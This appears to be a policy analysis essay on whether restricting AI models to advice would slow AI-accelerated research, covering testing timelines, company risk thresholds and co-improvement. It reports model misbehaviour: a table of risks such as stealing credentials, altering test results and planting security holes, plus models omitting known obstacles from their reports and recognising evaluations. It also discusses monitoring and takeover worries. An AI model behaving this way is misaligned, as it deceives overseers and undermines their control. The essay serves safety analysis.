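Advice matters much more when experiments are few and long. A project that needs ten two-week training experiments, run one after another, would take 140 days with no delays. If people take a day after each experiment to read the results and set up the next run, the project takes 150 days, or 7% longer. But if good advice lets them skip half of the experiments, it takes 75 days, including those delays. An agent that runs all ten without delay, but chooses experiments no better than the staff do, still needs 140 days.

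This advantage depends on models giving better advice than researchers could come up with themselves, which is uncertain. OpenAI's staff still think they are better than the agents at judging which ideas deserve attention, though one who works on initial training had no confidence that this would last. If the advice adds nothing, the project takes about five months with or without agents.

Large experiments also need engineers to prepare the code and someone to watch for faults. If a run on 10,000 chips stops at night and nobody restarts it for an hour, 10,000 chip-hours are wasted. An agent could respond at once. A non-autonomous model could read the error log when a script sent it and tell the engineer on call what to do, so the loss might be minutes instead of hours. Judging by their success rates at launching runs and writing serving code, agents are not yet reliable enough to handle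 the preparation without people.

A company that gave up agents could also shift its computing power to different work. In August 2026, after OpenAI restricted where its Astra models could run, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on them fell by 59% in a week. About 85% of the freed computing power went to other models. Those restrictions concerned security and left agents in use elsewhere, but a company under a rule against agents would have a similar incentive to reassign its chips. Researchers who could no longer conveniently run thousands of small tests would probably use some of the chips for larger experiments that need less attention.

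### Which research depends on action

Much of AI research would lose little if models could only answer, provided that scripts could run their code.

| Kind of research | Loss if the model can only answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Writing and grading training data | Almost none | The text itself is the product |
| Choosing large experiments and reading their results | Small | There are few decisions, and each run takes days or weeks |
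| Faster kernels, training settings and other searches with a score | Small with a script, large if a person starts every run | There are many short tests, and a program can check the results |
| Building research software | Considerable | The model has to run code often, and people can plan only some of the checks in advance |
| Repairing crashed runs and clusters | Large | Each check depends on what the last one found |
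| Open-ended projects | Uncertain | Poor judgement holds agents back as well |

Agents are strongest on tasks where a script can most easily replace their freedom to act. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that AI can handle software tasks about 20 times longer than those in METR's test suite when the results are easy to check. On randomly chosen internal tasks at AI companies, it can handle only shorter ones than in METR's suite. So on well-defined searches, where agents do best, a company could keep most of the gain without letting a model choose its next step. Autonomy helps more on untidy work such as repairs, but agents still need frequent help from people there.

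For now, a company that used strong models with people and scripts around them could probably keep a substantial part of the speed-up. Anthropic's flat code output in the chatbot years suggests that it would keep much less if its staff had to copy and paste every program. The difference in speed-up between advice and agents is also likely to grow. When an agent fails most long tasks, a person has to follow its work closely anyway, so approving each step adds little work. Agents' success rate on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13% to 35% in seven months. If it reaches 90%, researchers could leave an agent alone for most of a day, and a rule that made them return to approve every run would take away nearly all of that free time.

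## What faster progress does to the safety case

Suppose a company stops using AI agents, has people carry out everything its reasoning models suggest, and still doubles the pace of its AI research. The argument for Scientist AI would still hold, because a system without goals does not acquire them by giving good research advice. But the company would reach more powerful AI in half the time, and some dangers depend on how fast AI advances, however little autonomy the models have.

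### Harms that don't need an autonomous system

A faster pace leaves less time to test each model. If a company used to have six months for testing before the next model arrived, a doubled pace leaves it three. It can keep the six months only by making each model a bigger jump from the last. 80,000 Hours, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, describes how this builds up, with each shorter cycle leaving less time to check that a model is safe before it helps build its successor. Models that only answer questions raise the same problem, since researchers may rely on their code and advice before anyone has found the faults.

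Mistakes also become more serious when progress is faster. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed that it had overlooked a gap in its screening for help with chemical and biological weapons for eleven months, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026). At twice the old pace, models would gain 22 months' worth of capability during an oversight that long.

Testing is also becoming harder. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning they no longer separate one strong model from the next. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. AI can help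 by writing and grading new tests, but some faults appear only after many people have used a model for a while.

Governments have even less time. The first International AI Safety Report came out in January 2025, and by October Bengio, Clare and Prunkl had explained in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* why it had needed an early update. They also noted that the year's gains had come largely without bigger training runs. A law that applies only above a fixed amount of training compute could miss such gains, and better algorithms produce more of them.

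Better reasoning models also make better agents once someone connects them to tools. Suppose a company doesn't let its models act as agents for three years, while progress runs at twice the old pace. The models gain six years of progress at the old pace, and people get no experience with weaker agents. If new managers then drop the rule, or a thief copies the model, the first agents could be far more capable than any that people have learned to handle. Turning the model into an agent might not be instant, because a model trained only to answer may need more training before it can work reliably for hours. But companies have a strong commercial reason to build agents. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* advertises both models partly for long tasks with many steps.

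The gains may also stay inside a few companies. The Indian Express noted that the largest productivity gains Anthropic's staff reported came from a model the company had not released. If a company uses a model privately for six months at a doubled pace, everyone else, including regulators and outside safety researchers, falls a year's worth of progress behind. Secrecy about methods widens this gap, though it also keeps rivals from speeding up in the same way. No single company has publicly pulled far ahead, and thezvi reports that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra are almost level on the Epoch index, though this comparison leaves out unreleased models.

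### A steady doubling and an accelerating pace

If AI progress speeds up to a steady twice its old pace, companies and governments can prepare by starting earlier. Suppose a company needs 12 months to protect its models against theft and wants to finish before it builds a more dangerous model. Without the speedup, it has to start when that model is one year away. With the speedup, it has to start when the model is still two years away at the old pace.

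Acceleration breaks this rule of thumb. In the earlier toy case, the speed doubles after each year's worth of progress, so the same two years' worth takes less and less time:

| Pace | Time for two more years' worth of progress |
|---|---|
| Old pace | 24 months |
| Steady 2x | 12 months |
| Steady 10x | 2.4 months |
| Accelerating, at the start | 18 months |
| Accelerating, after three years' worth of progress | 2.25 months |

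In the last case, a company that began its 12-month project two years' worth of progress ahead would finish almost ten months too late. It would have had no warning from the early figures, because the accelerating process is behind the steady doubling for the first 18 months. Limits on chips and human work would eventually slow real progress, but they might come too late to help. OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework, as Transformer reported, described the same worry about a burst of gains that "could outstrip our ability to anticipate and react".

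Nobody knows which case applies. According to a statement by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat, METR thinks the pace could by default accelerate further. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, went much further after METR's assessment. According to thezvi's *Quickly, There's No Time*, he thinks AI systems could take over within six to 12 months and wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better. METR's findings do not establish anything so specific. It is easier to defend thezvi's own advice that a plan should not depend on having more time than 2027 allows, and should still work if the crucial events come later.

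Withholding agency helps with this uncertainty only if people still do enough of the work to prevent acceleration. Institutions can still plan around a steady doubling, though they have less time. If progress keeps accelerating despite this restriction, measures that take a fixed number of months may never catch up.

### What withholding agency still prevents

OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra describes ways a model could do harm while working on AI research. Many don't involve speed, and a ban on autonomous action would help with some more than others. The dangers in the table come from passages that thezvi quotes.

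| Danger | If the model can only answer |
|---|---|
| Obtaining passwords or a copy of a model | Mostly removed, because the model has no access of its own |
| Altering test results | Harder, because a person holds the results, though faulty test code could still distort them |
| Putting security holes into research software | Remains if people run the code without finding them |
| Producing unsuitable training data | Remains |
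| Giving misleading accounts of experiments | Remains, though a person can compare the account with the results |

A mild form of the last danger has already appeared. GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, a smaller model in the same family, were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. Such omissions could mislead a researcher as easily in a chat as in an agent's summary.

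With non-autonomous models, people would also see far more of the work. In August 2026 Anthropic had about 30,000 agents running at once on its main internal platform, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The company analysed more than a billion decisions that its research and engineering agents made that month. An automatic monitor checked actions before they took effect and blocked about one decision in 47,000. Another system reviewed the records afterwards and passed around 50 urgent cases a week to people. If a person had spent ten seconds approving each decision, the month's approvals would have needed about 17,000 full-time staff. People using non-autonomous models would approve larger pieces of work at a time, but they could not match that volume.

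Someone who approves an experiment can notice that it makes no sense or that its code does something odd, but can't see from one experiment that the company as a whole is moving too fast. For human oversight to prevent the harms of speed, somebody has to measure the overall pace and have the authority to stop the work.

The need for human work also limits the pace of progress, but only loosely. By Amdahl's law, it would rule out the extreme speeds in some forecasts while still allowing the doubling that worries METR. The limit weakens whenever staff hand over another task to a model. A company that wanted to limit its pace could do so more reliably with a direct rule, such as a minimum testing period before any model may help to build the next one.

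### Safety research and limits on permitted uses

The same models can speed up safety research. Business Today reports that in one week of July 2026, Anthropic devoted about 6% of its AI research compute to safety. Of the research compute that AI-driven work used, about 12% went to safety, so AI was not only helping to make models more capable. Anthropic calls both figures conservative and says compute is an imperfect measure because some safety research relies more on human expertise.

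That reliance also makes it harder for safety research to keep up. If AI doubles the pace of capability research but makes safety research only 1.5 times as fast, then each year safety falls behind by another six months of progress at the old pace. Chen and colleagues found that agents did well at correcting alignment failures that have good benchmarks. But safety also involves problems with no clear measure of success. A company could compensate by moving people and chips to safety research, but faster tools alone would not make it do so.

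Another option is to forbid using models for AI research. Companies already restrict some subjects. OpenAI, for example, planned to give the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that refuses fewer cybersecurity requests only to a small, separately approved group. But a restriction on AI research would mainly need to cover the company's own researchers. If a company refused only its customers' requests for help with AI research, its own research would continue at the same pace and its advantage over everyone else would grow.

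It would also be hard to define which requests count as AI research. A request to write a faster kernel may look like ordinary programming, and a question about noisy results may look like ordinary statistics. A complete ban on using models for AI research would prevent their use in safety research too, including the work on safe superintelligence that Bengio and colleagues want Scientist AI to do. A narrower rule might bar models from helping to train a more capable successor, with outside evaluators checking the company's records. Anthropic and OpenAI currently use their best models heavily for AI research.

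### Co-improvement

In *AI & Human Co-Improvement for Safer Co-Superintelligence*, Weston and Foerster (2025), two researchers at Meta, propose that developers build AI that does AI research with people instead of replacing them. People and AI would share every stage, from choosing a problem and designing benchmarks to running experiments and analysing errors. Developers would measure how well models collaborate on research and train them to do it better, much as they did with programming. The proposal does not require strictly non-autonomous models, since people and AI would run multi-step experiments together.

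Weston and Foerster claim that this would be faster and safer than aiming for AI that improves itself on its own. They offer no measurements to support either claim.

They argue that people working with AI will make faster progress because the two are currently good at different things and AI is not yet mature enough to improve itself fully. They also cite past breakthroughs such as the one in image recognition, which took ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, and AlexNet, a new neural network, and came after many dead ends. Anything that makes researchers more productive should bring the next breakthrough sooner. This is a good reason to expect AI help to be useful, but it doesn't show that people with AI will outpace AI working alone.

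Evidence from 2026 supports Weston and Foerster's view for the time being. Anthropic's staff attributed most of their speed-up to AI assistance, and reviewers rejected the papers that Kirgis and colleagues' agents produced alone. But when Chen and colleagues' agents had benchmarks to guide them, starting from a human idea made no difference on average. Weston and Foerster also expect AI to overtake people in more and more respects. The speed advantage of people working with AI would then shrink, as it did for human chess players paired with programs. While it lasts, this advantage supports the objection to withholding agency, because it means research can go very fast with people taking part throughout.

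The safety claim is plausible. People who take part in each step have more chances to notice a bad direction, while a system left to "solve AI" alone might pursue a goal that ignores human needs. But those chances help only if people use them, and careful checks take time. Weston and Foerster do not explain how a team should decide whether to make a check that would slow its research. A team facing competition may skip it.

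They also argue that more capable models can be safer. In their view, jailbreaks work because models do not understand that someone is tricking them. GPT-6.2 Astra is a partial counterexample. It is more capable than its predecessor, but thezvi reports that OpenAI found it less resistant to jailbreaks and had to adjust when it refuses requests. One model can't settle the question, but greater capability clearly does not bring resistance to jailbreaks automatically.

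Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to lead to a superintelligent system that can improve itself, the same result they expect from autonomous self-improvement. Co-improvement might be a safer route, but if they are right that it is faster, it would also leave less time to prepare. They prefer to publish research openly, with some exceptions for dangerous findings. Open publication would help spread the gains beyond a few companies, but it would also help more companies speed up.

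### Company thresholds for AI-driven acceleration

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, contains a threshold for the pace of progress itself. As Cotra summarises the version in force since July 2026, Anthropic reaches the threshold when both of these conditions hold:

1. It observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
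2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating AI research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

Neither condition depends on how independently the AI works. If advice counts as automation, a company whose staff only asked a model for advice could meet both. The threshold would then cover the central case in the objection from research speed.

Anthropic wrote in the filing for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, based on METR's assessment. Whether it has depends partly on how one reads the conditions. METR's estimate of about 2x applies to well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. Also, if AI supplied 80% of the increase, its own contribution is about 1.7x. That falls short if AI has to double the pace by itself, but not if AI only has to be the plausible main cause of a doubling.

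The two sides also disagree about when the acceleration became large enough. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report estimated that AI had less than doubled the pace of progress. METR reviewed the report's section on automated research, which covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. It agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed what METR calls an early warning threshold.

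These two findings are compatible, because a company should reach an early warning before the danger becomes severe. According to 80,000 Hours, Anthropic plans by this point to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development. Those measures would address theft and misbehaving models but would not slow the research. If Anthropic crossed the line by 15 July, nearly four months passed before METR published its review on 5 November, which at a doubled pace is more than seven months' worth of progress.

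METR had disagreed with Anthropic before about how to judge the risk. In February Anthropic argued that the catastrophic risk from its models automating research was very low, but METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the company had not adequately supported this. By August Anthropic rated the risk as low, but ai.rud.is found the company noticeably less sure of its judgement than before. Outsiders know about these doubts largely because Anthropic shared them, and thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* credits the company with disclosing a good deal that it did not have to.

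OpenAI bases its rules on what a model can do, and AI self-improvement is one of the categories it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 version, a model reached the High level if it helped every OpenAI researcher as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. The Critical level required either a superhuman AI researcher or producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Both levels can apply to research that people direct, though the superhuman researcher must be an agent.

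In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High for self-improvement, the first model it had released at that level. Sol did not reach it. According to thezvi, OpenAI used five tests:

| Test | What the model has to do |
|---|---|
| Internal Research Debugging | Find out why a real OpenAI experiment failed, from its code and logs |
| KernelGen 1P | Write a faster kernel for an OpenAI chip |
| NanoGPT | Cut the time needed to train a small language model to a set accuracy |
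| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a trained model on one task within a fixed budget |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Build and refine models for machine learning competitions |

A model could do the debugging test without any ability to act, since the answer is a diagnosis. It could also write a kernel for someone else to run. The other tests involve training models, which a person or a script would have to do for it.

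According to therandomarchivist's personal blog, *2027*, Astra cut training time in the NanoGPT test by an average of 42.87% and Sol by 14.59%. If so, Astra made training 1.75 times as fast and Sol about 1.17 times. The test used short experiments on a single type of chip, so these figures do not measure how much either model speeds up OpenAI's research overall.

For the new models, OpenAI strengthened its monitoring and the isolation of its internal training and tests. The passages in thezvi show that it designed its safeguards for malicious users and for models that take unauthorised actions. A researcher who uses good advice from an obedient model to finish an approved project in half the time falls into neither group.
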